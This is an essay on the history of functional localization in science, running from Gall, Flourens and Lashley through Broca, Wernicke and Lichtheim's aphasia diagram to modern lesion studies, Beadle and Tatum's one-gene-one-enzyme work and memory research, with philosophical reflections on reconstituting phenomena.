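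Gall also doubted that anyone could confine the damage to the part removed, or make the same cut twice. He disliked experiments on animals, but he asked his former assistant Johann Spurzheim to repeat Flourens's operations on hens, pigeons and rabbits while he watched. The animals still perceived and moved at will after losing much of both hemispheres, and the rabbits ran about and ate without help. Tizard agrees that the damage spread. Flourens worked before antiseptic surgery, and she thinks that infection and swelling must have injured much more of the pigeon's brain than he had cut. She has stronger evidence for the frog, which is hardly disabled when it loses its hemispheres under sterile conditions, so Flourens must have damaged other parts as well.

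Flourens's animals were also a poor choice for this question. Gall complained that nobody could equate a hen's brain with a human's. Birds lack the layered, folded cortex of large mammals, and frogs have very little that resembles cortex, so even a perfect experiment on them could not show whether a monkey's cortex has specialized regions.

Flourens tested his animals only by watching what they did. An animal can behave almost normally in its cage after a small, clean removal of cortex, and only a special test will show what it has lost. Gall asked how Flourens could tell whether a bird had lost the instinct to reproduce after he removed its cerebellum, since the bird would not live long enough to show him. Observers could overlook deficits even in people. In 1876 the physiologist David Ferrier wrote that Phineas Gage, an American whose frontal lobe had been pierced by an iron bar, had had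 few or no symptoms, although Gage later became the standard example of a man changed by frontal damage.

A finer test would not have helped much as long as Flourens was trying to locate perception, judgement and will, the philosophers' general powers that Gall had rejected. Willing is involved in almost everything a pigeon does, so damage almost anywhere is likely to reduce it. If Flourens had asked whether the bird could still move its left wing or see objects on its right, he might have got a different answer for each region. Some evidence of this kind already existed from the eighteenth century, when the surgeon François Pourfour du Petit examined the brain of an officer who was paralysed on the left side after a rapier thrust beneath his right eye, and found an abscess at the front of the right hemisphere. He then damaged the brains of dogs and found that the paralysis was always on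 the side opposite the wound.

Tizard thinks that scientists overlooked this evidence because Flourens's conclusion agreed with what they already believed. Most of them held that the mind is a single immaterial substance, with no parts that could be in different places. Flourens's view of the hemispheres remained accepted for about forty years.

The case of the cerebellum was clearer. Gall and Flourens had made incompatible claims about it, and Flourens was right that it coordinates movement. Gall called this "much more a singular idea than a true discovery". He also argued that one part of the brain can have both a general vital function and a special one, which would allow him to accept almost any effect of removing the cerebellum and still place his organ there.

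### Goltz's dog and Ferrier's monkeys

Opinion turned against Flourens in the 1860s and 1870s, especially after Gustav Fritsch and Eduard Hitzig made a dog's limbs move by stimulating particular points of its cortex. Ferrier confirmed this in dogs and monkeys, and physiologists spent the next thirty years mapping the cortex by stimulating and removing parts of it.

Their maps disagreed. Ferrier placed sight in the angular gyrus, a fold towards the back of the side of the brain, while Hermann Munk correctly placed it in the occipital lobes at the very back. Tizard suggests that Ferrier had accidentally cut the fibres that run to the occipital lobes and not removed the lobes completely. After removing the frontal lobes, Munk reported paralysis of the trunk, Ferrier reported paralysis of the muscles that move the head and eyes, and Edward Schäfer found no symptoms.

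Friedrich Goltz, a physiologist in Strasbourg, thought the cortex had no specialized centres. He and Ferrier debated this at the International Medical Congress in London in August 1881. Goltz presented a dog that could still walk, see and hear after he had removed large parts of its cortex. Ferrier presented two monkeys. One was paralysed on one side after Ferrier had removed part of the motor region in the opposite hemisphere, and the other was deaf after he had removed part of both temporal lobes. Colleagues later examined the brains and found that Ferrier's removals were where he had said, and that Goltz's dog had lost less of its cortex than Goltz believed.

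The result favoured Ferrier, but Goltz may also have been right about what he saw. Dogs depend less on the cortex for walking than monkeys do, so the two animals could have behaved differently. But Goltz could not infer that the missing cortex had no special function, because the remaining cortex might have taken over, or structures below the cortex might have been enough for the simple behaviour he was testing. Physiologists on the other side made a similar mistake. They understood little about how the cortex works with the structures beneath it, and when a function survived the removal of one area, they assumed that its centre must be in another area of cortex.

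The localizers assigned brain regions to movement and the senses, whereas Gall had assigned organs to traits of character. Most of them thought that higher mental processes arise from associations between movement and the senses. Munk found, much as Flourens had, that any damage to the cortex reduces intelligence and that larger damage reduces it more. He explained this without equipotentiality by proposing that each region stores its own sensory images and that intelligence draws on all of them, so losing any region reduces it. The same observation was therefore compatible with both one undivided organ and many specialized ones.

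### Lashley's rats

Experimenters made little progress on this until they could measure what an animal had lost. W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate* credits the American psychologist Shepherd Ivory Franz with the first step, a 1902 study of cats that he had trained to escape from a puzzle box before he operated on them. In a later study of ten monkeys and cats, he found that removing both frontal lobes made the animals lose a recently learned escape, but they could relearn it in about as many trials as it had first taken. As controls, he cut only the membrane around the brain, removed one frontal lobe, or removed other lobes.

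Karl Lashley used the same sequence of training, operating and retraining, with enough animals for statistics. He also examined the brains after death to see how much he had removed. In *Brain Mechanisms and Intelligence* (1929) he described running fifty rats through mazes before and after damaging their cortex. The loss was roughly proportional to the amount of cortex destroyed, and equal amounts of damage in any of the main regions caused about the same loss. One can write the result as

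extra errors ≈ *k* × *p*

where *p* is the percentage of cortex destroyed and *k* is larger for more complicated mazes but the same for every region. That *k* doesn't depend on the region is equipotentiality, and that errors grow with *p* is mass action.

Lashley applied these principles to fewer functions than Flourens had. Only damage to the visual cortex disturbed a rat's ability to tell a bright surface from a dim one, so he accepted that some functions are localized, but he thought that the more complex ones are not. The Gestalt psychologists influenced this view by arguing that the behaviour of some wholes can't be explained by studying their elements. He suggested that the brain works through differences of electrical potential spread across the cortex rather than through connections between particular cells.

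The psychologist Walter Hunter and the physiologist Ivan Pavlov had a simpler explanation. A rat in a maze can use several senses, each with its own area of cortex. Suppose it relies equally on sight, smell, touch and the feeling of its own movements, and each has a quarter of the cortex. If Lashley destroys a tenth of the cortex, all within the area for sight, the rat loses 40 per cent of its visual cues, which is a tenth of all its cues. If he destroys the same amount of the area for touch, it also loses a tenth of all its cues. The number of errors would then depend on how much cortex he destroyed, not where, even though every region has its own function.

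Lashley tried to rule this out by removing the senses directly. Rats learned a maze just as well after he removed their eyes or cut the nerve paths that carry the feeling of movement. The nerve-cutting result is weak evidence, because later experiments suggested that these signals can reach the brain by a route around the cut. The result with blinded rats is stronger evidence. If a rat learns the maze just as well without sight, damage to its visual cortex should not impair its learning either, unless that cortex does something besides seeing.

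Other psychologists tested whether the location of the damage matters. In 1941 C. B. Finley removed about 10 per cent of the cortex, all from the visual area, and found that the rats learned mazes in the dark as well as normal rats did. J. M. Pickett trained blind rats in a maze that they had to learn by feeling their own movements. Damage towards the front of the cortex caused some loss, while damage to the visual area caused little. Location mattered in both experiments, as Hunter and Pavlov had predicted. Tizard thought the conflicting results could not be reconciled without further experiments.

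Running a maze combines several operations, as does the tennis forehand, which Petersen and Fiez said has no brain area of its own. A rat that has lost one of these operations may still reach the food by relying on the others, and counting its errors does not show which one it has lost. When Lashley gave his rats a task that depended on a single sense, he was able to localize it in the cortex.

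## Broca, Wernicke and the connected centres of language

In 1861 most physiologists still accepted Flourens's view that the cerebral hemispheres act as a single organ, and Gall's list of faculties had discredited the idea that different regions have different functions. The French physician Jean-Baptiste Bouillaud had kept one of Gall's faculties, speech, and placed it somewhere in the frontal lobes after comparing many patients with their autopsies. His son-in-law Ernest Auburtin defended the idea that spring at the Anthropological Society of Paris. According to *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M*, Auburtin had tested it by lightly pressing a blade on the wound of a man who had shot himself in the forehead. The man stopped talking until Auburtin lifted the blade.

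When opponents described patients with badly damaged frontal lobes who had talked until they died, Auburtin answered that the damage must have missed the part that matters for speech. This answer made the doctrine hard to refute with such cases, but he promised to give it up if anyone showed him a patient who had lost only speech and whose frontal lobes were healthy. A few days later, a patient suitable for this test arrived on Paul Broca's ward.

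### Leborgne and Lelong

Louis Victor Leborgne made wooden forms for hats until he lost his speech at thirty, and he spent the next 21 years in the Bicêtre hospital. In *Remarks on the Seat of the Faculty of Articulated Language*, Broca reports that Leborgne answered every question with "tan, tan" and a gesture, and had one swearword for when people failed to understand him. Yet he could tell the time from a watch. When asked how long he had been at Bicêtre, he opened his hand four times and then raised one finger. He showed the order in which his illness had progressed by pointing to his tongue, then his right arm, then his right leg. Some of his answers were wrong (he claimed to have children), and Broca thought his intelligence had declined, but not enough to explain why he couldn't speak.

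Broca called the disorder aphemia. He distinguished the general faculty of language, which connects ideas with signs of any kind, from the faculty of articulating words, and he thought Leborgne had lost only the second. He was unsure whether this second faculty was a memory for the movements of speech, which a child acquires slowly, or part of the general ability to coordinate muscles.

Before Leborgne died, Broca invited Auburtin to examine him, and Auburtin predicted that the damage had begun in a frontal lobe. This was a better test than any of Gall's, because Auburtin made his prediction before anyone could see the brain. At the autopsy Broca found a cavity the size of a hen's egg in the left hemisphere. The damage had destroyed the back half of the third frontal convolution, the lowest of the three folds that run front to back along the side of the frontal lobe. It had also destroyed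 the insula (a patch of cortex hidden beneath the surface) and parts of the second convolution, the striate body deeper down, and the temporal lobe. The whole brain weighed 987 grams, about 400 less than average.

The damage to Leborgne's brain was extensive, so Broca tried to work out where it had started. For ten years Leborgne had lost only his speech, and then the right side of his body slowly became paralysed. Broca assumed that the disease had started where the most tissue was missing, in the third frontal convolution, and that the paralysis began when it reached the striate body, which he regarded as a motor organ. This is plausible, but nobody had seen the brain during those first ten years. Broca considered it extremely probable that the faculty of articulate speech lies in the frontal lobe, but only possible that it lies in a particular convolution, and he asked for more cases.

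Broca's next case, described in *Paul Broca's historic cases* (Dronkers, Plaisant and colleagues, 2007), came within months. Lelong was an 84-year-old man who could say only five words after a stroke a year earlier: *oui*, *non*, *toujours* (always), *tois* (a mispronounced *trois*, which he used for every number) and *Lelo*, for his own name. His damage was much smaller than Leborgne's, but Broca wrote that it "occupied exactly the same seat" (quoted in Hektoen International, 2021). By 1865 Broca had noticed that nearly all such patients had damage on the left side of the brain. The physician Marc Dax may have noticed this before him.

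Broca's own view of language was more complex than the idea of "Broca's area" as the seat of speech. He had localized one ability within language, and he later distinguished aphemia from verbal amnesia, in which the patient loses the words themselves. *A key text in the history of acquired language disorders* describes an 1869 paper in which he distinguished four elements of language and several forms of aphasia (the general name for language disorders after brain damage).

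### Wernicke's second centre

In 1874 Carl Wernicke, a physician in Breslau, described patients with nearly the opposite trouble. They talked fluently, but many of their words were wrong or malformed, and they understood little speech, although they were not deaf. Wernicke traced this to damage in the upper fold of the left temporal lobe.

Wernicke proposed that the region now named after him stores the sound-images of words, that Broca's region stores images of the movements needed to say them, and that fibres connect the two. In his account, a child who learns to speak by imitation links each sound-image to a movement-image, and in adults the sound-images continue to guide the choice of words. Someone who loses the sound-images can therefore no longer understand speech. She can still speak, because the movement-images are intact, but she makes mistakes because she no longer has the sound-images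 to correct her choice of words.

Wernicke revised the model of language much as Neuberg revised the model of fermentation. He kept the part that an earlier researcher had found, gave it a smaller job, and added another part and a connection, which made the model a complex localization. The new model also explained why patients' speech can go wrong although the speech centre is healthy, which a list of centres alone would not predict.

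The theory's weak point was its account of what the centres contained. Meyer (1905), in *Aphasia*, complained that Wernicke gave no hint of how a sound-image works. Wernicke also claimed that each word joins definite elements of one centre to definite elements of the other, although there was no evidence that either centre was subdivided. He later became more cautious, and when he republished his papers in *Gesammelte Aufsätze* (1892), he added notes correcting errors, some of which he had taken on trust from others.

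### Cutting Lichtheim's diagram

Ludwig Lichtheim, a German physician working in Bern, turned the model into a diagram in 1885, in *On Aphasia*. It has three centres. A holds the sound-images of words, M holds the movement-images, and B (for *Begriffe*, concepts) supplies their meaning. The ear feeds A, and M drives the muscles of speech. Links also join A to B, B to M, and A to M, so each task has its own route:

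- understanding: ear → A → B
- repeating: ear → A → M → mouth
- speaking: B → M → mouth, while A checks the words through its link with M

The *Lecturer's Précis* of Lichtheim's paper admires the way a different syndrome follows from damage to each centre and each link. One can work them out by deleting one item at a time:

| What is damaged | Understands speech | Repeats words | Speaks unprompted | Usual name |
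|---|---|---|---|---|
| ear–A link | no | no | yes | subcortical sensory aphasia |
| A | no | no | fluently, with wrong words | Wernicke's aphasia |
| A–B link | no | yes | fluently, with wrong words | transcortical sensory aphasia |
| A–M link | yes | poorly | fluently, with wrong words | conduction aphasia |
| B–M link | yes | yes | hardly | transcortical motor aphasia |
| M | yes | no | hardly | Broca's aphasia |
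| M–mouth link | yes | no | hardly | subcortical motor aphasia |

Conduction aphasia is the most surprising row. Suppose a stroke cuts only the link between A and M. The patient understands what she hears, because it passes from A to B. She also speaks fluently, because what she wants to say passes from B to M. She makes mistakes, though, because A can no longer check her words. She ought to fail at repeating a word, which looks like the easiest of the three tasks, because its sound reaches A but can't get to M.

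She still has a detour through B. If B carries meanings and not sounds, she might hear "the doctor was late" and say "the physician came late". She should be completely unable to repeat a made-up word such as "blint", because it has no meaning for B to carry. The prediction therefore depends on an assumption about what B can transmit, as well as on the lines in the diagram.

The last two rows of the table are identical. To tell the two disorders apart, Lichtheim checked whether the patient could still write, and he asked patients who couldn't speak to squeeze his hand once for each syllable of the word they wanted. Patients who could do this still had the word in mind and had lost only the ability to say it.

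### What the diagram predicted and what Lichtheim fitted to it

Wernicke had deduced conduction aphasia from his model in 1874, before neurologists recognized it as a separate disorder. He expected patients to understand speech well but use the wrong words, and Lichtheim added that they would fail to repeat what they heard. These predictions were testable, because a patient with a broken link between the language centres who could still repeat speech perfectly would have contradicted them. They held up well, and conduction aphasia is now a standard diagnosis.

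The prediction of where the damage lies has held up less well. In 2011 Bradley Buchsbaum and colleagues compared the brains of patients with conduction aphasia and found that the damage overlapped most in a patch of cortex where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. Many of these patients had therefore lost a processing area as well as, or instead of, a connection between two others.

Other features of the diagram came from the patients it was supposed to explain. If A corrects speech through its link with M, cutting the link between A and B should not impair speech. But such patients do use wrong words, so the model needs the added assumption that A can correct speech only while connected to B. For reading and writing, Lichtheim added two more centres and chose their connections to fit the cases he knew. He drew B as a single point for simplicity but thought that concepts involve much of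 the brain, so an autopsy could hardly confirm that a link to B had been cut.

The diagram also has no single cut that produces the most common symptom of aphasia, difficulty finding words. Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, call this difficulty the hallmark of aphasia and note that it occurs in every type and at every level of severity.

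### Freud, Marie and Head

Sigmund Freud was a neurologist before he invented psychoanalysis, and in 1891 he published a short book against the diagrams, translated as *On Aphasia* (Freud, 1953). Lichtheim had explained transcortical motor aphasia, in which the patient can repeat words but hardly speaks unprompted, by a cut between B and M. Freud borrowed an idea from the English neurologist Charlton Bastian, who thought a damaged centre can go on working at a lower level. It first stops responding to the will, but for a while it still responds to a stimulus such as a word just heard. A weakened M would therefore produce the same symptoms with every link intact.

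This objection applies to much more than one syndrome. Lichtheim's method treats each part as either present or absent, but a stroke often leaves a part damaged but still working, and then the hardest task fails first. Freud proposed one continuous speech area in the left hemisphere instead of separate centres. He argued that damage near its edges causes distinct symptoms because those edges border the cortex for hearing, sight or movement. He still thought the site of the damage mattered, but he wrongly doubted that conduction aphasia existed in the form Lichtheim described.

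Pierre Marie, who had trained under Broca, claimed in the title of a 1906 article that the third left frontal convolution plays no special role in language. According to *An Atypical Presentation of Motor Aphasia*, he attributed Broca's aphasia to combined damage to Wernicke's region and two deep structures, the putamen and pallidum. Jules Dejerine, his main opponent, replied that damage to Broca's area is essential, but granted that damage to the insula, the parietal region and the underlying fibres contributes. Leborgne's brain couldn't settle the dispute because the damage extended beyond the frontal lobe into the temporal lobe and deep structures. Marie also examined Lelong's brain and decided that it had merely shrunk with age.

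Henry Head, a British neurologist, treated soldiers with head wounds during the First World War. In his 1926 book on aphasia he mocked Lichtheim and his successors as "the diagram makers" and accused them of trimming their cases to fit their drawings. He gave his own patients a fixed series of graded tests and found that they rarely lost speaking, reading or understanding as a whole. The same man might manage a task one day and fail it the next. Head concluded that the wounds disturb the use of symbols in general, and he was as sceptical of separate language centres as Lashley was of separate centres for maze learning in rats. His accusation was fair for the parts of the diagram that Lichtheim had fitted after the fact, but less so for conduction aphasia. Head himself still proposed four types of aphasia, each with a rough location in the brain.

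### Broca's two brains in a scanner

Broca had preserved both brains in alcohol without slicing them. When Dronkers and colleagues scanned them with magnetic resonance imaging, they found that the worst of Leborgne's frontal damage lay further forward than the region now called Broca's area. His insula was completely gone, as was the entire length of the superior longitudinal fasciculus, a bundle of nerve fibres that connects the back of the hemisphere with the front. In places the left hemisphere was only half as wide as the right.

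Lelong's brain had shrunk severely, as Marie had said, but it also had damage from a stroke. The stroke had destroyed only the rear part of what is now called Broca's area, and there were small areas of damage in the same bundle of fibres. His insula had shrunk but was otherwise undamaged.

Both men therefore had damage to Broca's area and to the fibres beneath it, so their cases can't show which of the two matters.

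In the 1970s the neurologist J. P. Mohr and his colleagues collected cases of stroke that had damaged only Broca's area and its immediate surroundings. These patients were mute at first, but their speech improved quickly and they had no lasting disorder of language. Patients whose Broca's aphasia persisted had much larger lesions that also included the insula and neighbouring cortex.

### Recovery after stroke

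Gajardo-Vidal, Lorca-Puls and colleagues (2021), in *Damage to Broca's area does not contribute to long-term speech production outcome*, tried to separate the two by studying 134 people who had had a stroke centred on the left frontal lobe at least three months earlier. Each person described a picture aloud and was scored on words, grammar and speed, with a score of 60 or below counting as impaired. Gajardo-Vidal and colleagues also calculated how much of each of nine brain regions the stroke had destroyed.

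Damage to the rear half of Broca's area (area 44 on the standard map) predicted a poor score as long as the analysis included only Broca's area. When they added the other regions, it no longer did. The only region that still mattered was the front part of the arcuate fasciculus, which belongs to the bundle destroyed in Leborgne. Strokes tend to damage both regions together, with a correlation of 0.63. One can divide the apparent effect of area 44 accordingly:

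total effect = direct effect + effect through the fibres

−0.436 ≈ −0.090 − 0.345

The numbers are standardized, so −0.436 means that a patient with one standard deviation more damage to area 44 scores 0.436 standard deviations lower on average. About four-fifths of this difference arises because such patients usually have damaged fibres too. The remaining direct effect was too small to distinguish from zero, and a Bayesian analysis favoured no effect by more than eight to one.

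They also compared small groups whose strokes were of similar size:

| Main damage | Patients | Mean speech score |
|---|---|---|
| area 44, fibres mostly spared | 7 | 62.9 |
| fibres, area 44 mostly spared | 7 | 55.4 |
| both | 8 | 55.5 |

Patients who had lost Broca's area did better than those who had lost its connection, and were on average within the normal range. This is evidence against the idea that the fibres matter only because they connect Broca's area to the rest of the brain, since losing the area should then be at least as bad as losing its connection.

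The groups are small, and nobody in the study had damage to Broca's area alone. The front segment of the arcuate fasciculus runs so close to the long segment that damage to one almost always came with damage to the other (a correlation of 0.915), so the study can't determine which bundle matters. It also tested people months after their strokes, when other regions may have taken over the work. The study shows that people can usually recover their speech without Broca's area, but the area may still do something important in a healthy brain, as Gajardo-Vidal and colleagues acknowledge.

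Neurosurgeons wrote to the journal that surgery had already produced relevant evidence. In *Reply* (2021), Lorca-Puls, Gajardo-Vidal and colleagues repeated that the result holds whatever the size of the stroke. The surgical evidence also supports this result. *Beyond Broca's and Wernicke's*, a 2023 review, reports that speech problems after an operation usually come from removing the sensory and motor cortex or part of the parietal lobe, not Broca's area, and improve within about a month. But tumours often grow slowly, so a patient's brain may have reorganized before surgery.

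### Are the classic types of aphasia real?

Clinicians still use Lichtheim's types, and there is evidence that they correspond to lesion sites. Naeser and Hayward (1978), in *Lesion localization in aphasia with cranial computed tomography*, scanned 19 stroke patients with five types of aphasia, including four with conduction aphasia, and found a good match between type and site. But there were only three or four patients of each type. *The anatomy of aphasia revisited* (2000) examined 107 patients, and its raters judged the scans without knowing the symptoms. It found that halting speech depended on damage to the frontal lobe or the putamen, which partly supports both Broca and Marie.

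Strokes follow the arteries, so a reliable match between symptoms and damaged sites doesn't show that each type of aphasia is the loss of one language function. Gajardo-Vidal and colleagues point out that a branch of the middle cerebral artery supplies Broca's area. A clot near the start of this branch also cuts off blood to neighbouring regions, so the same group of symptoms recurs across patients. If the arteries ran differently, neurologists would probably have named different types. Diseases that slowly degrade the language regions don't follow the arteries, and they produce a different set of syndromes.

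Many researchers therefore map individual symptoms instead of types of aphasia. Fridriksson and colleagues classified the errors of stroke patients, such as saying "goat" for another animal or getting the sounds of the right word wrong. They predicted from these errors which of 24 regions were damaged, and used the result to interpret the errors of damaged language models. Errors of meaning were associated with damage along a lower route through the temporal lobe, and errors of sound with damage along an upper route towards the frontal lobe. These routes resemble Lichtheim's links from A to B and from A to M, though each now contains several regions. Fridriksson and colleagues report that the best methods explain over 60 per cent of the variation in severity between patients using only the location of the damage.

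Recent accounts of healthy brains have also moved away from two centres. In *Apport de l'imagerie cérébrale pour comprendre les déficits linguistiques*, Jacquemot and Lunven (2025) say the two-centre model is extremely simple and falls far short of explaining what patients lose. They prefer a model in which understanding, producing and repeating speech each have several components, and these interact with attention and working memory. The 2023 review divides Broca's area into a part that responds selectively to language and a part that supports many kinds of demanding tasks.

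In 2024 Evelina Fedorenko, Anna Ivanova and Tamar Regev argued that the frontal and temporal language areas form one network, which people use both to understand language and to produce it. On this view the network is a real unit, but it isn't divided into a centre for understanding and a centre for speaking, as Wernicke proposed. Other researchers still think different parts of the network specialize, for instance in grammar or in the sounds of words.

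## Changing what has to be explained after a localization fails

If Fedorenko and her colleagues are right about the language network, Wernicke would have had to change his description of the task, because better evidence about lesions would not have supported his two centres. Bechtel and Richardson call this kind of change "reconstituting the phenomenon".

The description of a phenomenon determines which parts a researcher should look for, because what belongs to a mechanism depends on what is relevant to the phenomenon, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Someone who asks why a bedroom stays warm has to include the insulation in the walls, but someone who asks why the radiators are hot can ignore it. But a new description can also be an excuse, as when Gall allowed the cerebellum a second function so that he could keep his organ there.

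Bechtel and Richardson's main example is biochemical genetics. Geneticists had tried to explain how genes produce visible traits, but they made much faster progress once they asked how genes affect individual chemical reactions.

### Garrod's patients

In alkaptonuria, a rare inherited condition, the urine turns dark when it stands in air. The cause is homogentisic acid, which the body makes from tyrosine, a component of protein. Garrod (1902), in *The Incidence of Alkaptonuria*, argued that the condition was an alternative course of metabolism and not a disease. His patients seemed healthy, some of them into old age. They excreted several grams of the acid a day, while other people excreted none, and he knew of nobody in between. (Physicians later found that the condition damages the joints in middle age.)

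Garrod, a London physician, also asked about his patients' parents. In six of the ten families in which neither parent had the condition, the parents were first cousins, although at most about 3 per cent of English marriages were between first cousins. Bateson saw that a rare recessive factor would explain this. If one in a thousand copies of a gene is defective, a child of unrelated parents has about a one in a million chance of inheriting two defective copies. A child of first cousins has a one in sixteen chance of inheriting the same ancestral copy from both sides, so the condition appears in about one in 16,000 such children. If 3 per cent of children are born to first cousins, those children make up about two-thirds of cases.

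In 1902 Garrod could not say why his patients with alkaptonuria failed to break down homogentisic acid, and he made no claim about enzymes. *Genes and chemical reactions in Neurospora* (Beadle, 1958) describes the explanation he had by 1908. Most people have an enzyme that splits the carbon ring of homogentisic acid. People with alkaptonuria lack it because they lack the normal form of one gene, so the acid accumulates, as phosphoglyceric acid does in yeast poisoned with fluoride. Garrod realized that he could use such a block to trace the earlier steps. When patients ate more tyrosine, or the related compound phenylalanine, they excreted almost exactly as much extra homogentisic acid as expected if the body makes it from these compounds.

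Geneticists paid little attention to alkaptonuria. Beadle found that, apart from Bateson's book and a few others of its time, no widely used genetics textbook mentioned it before the 1940s. Biochemists took about fifty years to confirm that the enzyme is missing from a patient's liver.

### Two red eyes

George Beadle, an American geneticist, at first tried to explain visible traits. In Paris in 1935, he and Boris Ephrussi transplanted the tissue that becomes the eye from one fruit-fly larva into the body of another. They tested 26 mutations that change eye colour. The new host clearly changed the colour of the eye for only two of them, vermilion and cinnabar. Both mutants have bright red eyes because they lack a brown pigment. In a normal host, both kinds of eye developed the normal colour, so the host must have supplied something that the eye could not make.

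Beadle and Ephrussi wanted to know whether the two mutants lacked the same substance. If they did, neither mutant could help the other, and an eye moved between them would stay bright red. If they lacked two unrelated substances, each could supply what the other needed, and both eyes would become normal. Instead, a vermilion eye in a cinnabar host became normal, while a cinnabar eye in a vermilion host stayed red. To explain this, they proposed that the body makes one substance from the other:

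precursor → first substance → second substance → brown pigment

The vermilion mutation blocks the first step and the cinnabar mutation blocks the second. A cinnabar host can still make the first substance, and a vermilion eye can turn that into pigment. A vermilion host makes neither substance, so it can't supply the one a cinnabar eye needs. Several years later chemists identified the two substances as kynurenine and 3-hydroxykynurenine.

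Finding them was slow, and Beadle expected it to be just as slow for most other traits. Beadle and Tatum (1941), in *Genetic Control of Biochemical Reactions in Neurospora*, gave two reasons. Geneticists could usually study a mutation only if the organism survived it, so they mostly saw reactions at the ends of pathways, which the organism can do without. Many visible traits are also differences of shape, which probably depend on too many reactions to disentangle. Beadle and the biochemist Edward Tatum therefore reversed the procedure, starting with known substances and looking for mutations that stopped an organism from making them.

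### The Neurospora experiment

They chose *Neurospora crassa*, a red bread mould. It can live on sugar, inorganic salts and a single vitamin, biotin, so it must make its other vitamins and its amino acids itself. For most of its life it has only one set of chromosomes, so a defective gene has no normal partner to hide it. They worked as follows:

1. They irradiated the mould's asexual spores and crossed them with a strain of the opposite mating type.
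2. They took single sexual spores from these crosses and grew each one on a rich medium containing yeast extract, which can keep a mould alive even if it has lost the ability to make some nutrient.
3. They moved a little of each culture to a minimal medium, which contained only what normal mould needs. If it stopped growing, it had probably lost the ability to make something in the rich medium.
4. They added nutrients to the minimal medium one at a time to find out which one restored growth.
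5. They crossed the mutant with the normal strain. The mould packs its sexual spores in sets of eight, and if one gene is responsible, four should grow without the nutrient and four should not.

Beadle and Tatum feared that a long run of failures would make them give up, so they prepared more than a thousand cultures before testing any. The 299th needed vitamin B6, the 1,085th needed vitamin B1, and a third mutant needed p-aminobenzoic acid. Horowitz, a biochemist who joined their laboratory, writes in the memoir *Fifty Years Ago* (1991) that the 1941 paper reported the inheritance of only the first mutant, but that all three turned out to have defects in single genes.

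Mutants that need the same nutrient can also reveal the order of the steps that lead to it. In 1944 Adrian Srb and Norman Horowitz studied mutants that could not grow without the amino acid arginine, and found three kinds:

| Blocked step | Grows with ornithine | Grows with citrulline | Grows with arginine |
|---|---|---|---|
| before ornithine | yes | yes | yes |
| ornithine to citrulline | no | yes | yes |
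| citrulline to arginine | no | no | yes |

The mould therefore makes ornithine first, then citrulline, then arginine. The reasoning is the same as with the flies' eyes, but the experimenters could buy the intermediates instead of spending years identifying them.

In 1925 the biologist E. B. Wilson wrote that all the hereditary material takes part, directly or indirectly, in producing every trait. Horowitz thinks this was correct in an uninteresting sense and wrong in a more important one. Morgan's group had abandoned unit-characters because many genes affect each trait, and that remained true. But a geneticist who asks which gene the mould needs to turn ornithine into citrulline may well find only one. The way the mutations were inherited can't explain this difference, because Tatum and Beadle report in *Biochemical Genetics of Neurospora* that mutants with an abnormal shape also differed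 from normal mould in single genes. They could identify what the vitamin mutants had lost, but not what the misshapen ones had lost.

### Correcting "one gene, one enzyme"

In 1945 Beadle proposed that each gene determines one enzyme. He later insisted that an idea like this had led him to the mould experiments, not the other way round.

The procedure favoured the hypothesis, however. It could find a mutant only if something in the rich medium kept it alive. If a gene had several essential functions, the medium would probably fail to replace at least one of them, and the mould would die before anyone could study it. A partial remedy came by accident, when researchers at the drug company Merck noticed that mutant 299 could grow without vitamin B6 in a less acidic medium. Beadle's group then looked for mutants that were defective only at certain temperatures. They could keep these alive at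 a safe temperature even if the missing product was too large to enter the cell, so they could study genes that the original method would have missed. Beadle reports that Horowitz and his colleagues weighed the evidence for and against the hypothesis and remained convinced of its value.

Biologists had to change the "one gene, one enzyme" hypothesis to "one gene, one polypeptide". Many proteins are not enzymes, and some enzymes consist of different chains, called polypeptides, that are encoded by different genes.

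*Isoforms in action* describes a further correction in 1977, when groups led by Phillip Sharp and Richard Roberts found that the messenger RNA of a virus, which carries the instructions for a protein, does not match one unbroken stretch of DNA. The cell copies a longer stretch, cuts pieces out of the copy and joins the rest, in a process called splicing. A cell can also splice copies of the same gene in different ways. *The emergence of the postgenomic gene* gives the example of *PTC7*, a yeast gene with one removable piece. The cell makes one protein if it removes the piece and a slightly different one if it leaves the piece in, so this single gene has two polypeptides. *The Many Roads from Alternative Splicing to Cancer* therefore concludes that biologists can no longer accept the hypothesis in its original form, although it was fruitful when Beadle proposed it.

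### Dividing memory

In 1953, an operation removed tissue from the medial temporal lobes of the patient H.M. He lost some of his old memories and could no longer form new memories of events. The obvious conclusion was that the missing tissue forms new memories, which would be a direct localization. But in 1962 Brenda Milner reported that H.M. had learned to trace the outline of a star while seeing his hand and the star only in a mirror. This is hard at first because the hand seems to go the wrong way. He made fewer errors over three days, although he did not remember having done the task before.

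Suzanne Corkin found in 1968 that H.M. could learn other motor skills. In 1980 Neal Cohen and Larry Squire showed that other patients with amnesia could learn to read mirror-reversed words at a normal rate, so the spared learning was not limited to movement. Psychologists now distinguish declarative memory, for facts and events that a person can consciously recall, from procedural memory, which includes skills. The tissue that H.M. lost is necessary for forming new declarative memories.

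Endel Tulving further divided declarative memory into episodic memory for events in one's own life and semantic memory for facts. Bechtel's *Mechanisms in Cognitive Psychology* (2008) cites the patient K.C., who lost all his episodic memory after a head injury in 1981 but kept much of his general knowledge, including facts about his own life. With long training he could also learn new facts. H.M. had lost the ability to form new memories of either kind.

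### Progress or rescue

When a localization fails, scientists can nearly always find a description under which part of it was right. The new description is progress if it leads to new predictions or unites findings made independently, and a rescue if it only protects the old claim. The philosopher Imre Lakatos drew a similar distinction between progressive and degenerating research programmes.

The change from traits to reaction steps was progress. It implied that researchers could find mutants that a single compound would restore to normal growth, whereas they should have found hardly any if every gene had affected every reaction a little. It also connected Garrod's patients with the flies' eyes and the mould's vitamins. Beadle and Ephrussi had not read Garrod when they proposed their chain, so they reached a similar idea independently. Beadle said he had only rediscovered what Garrod saw.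 Horowitz doubts this, because Garrod's knowledge of genetics seems to have stopped around 1910, and nobody showed that an enzyme was a protein until 1926. But the findings fit together even if Garrod had a vaguer idea of a gene than Beadle did.

The change from "one gene, one enzyme" to "one gene, one polypeptide" was also progress, because the new version predicts that when an enzyme has two kinds of chain, mutations in either of two genes can disable it. A biologist could try to rescue "one gene, one polypeptide" from splicing by defining a gene as whatever produces one polypeptide and counting *PTC7* as two genes. No experiment could then contradict the claim, but the new definition would not help anyone predict what happens in yeast.

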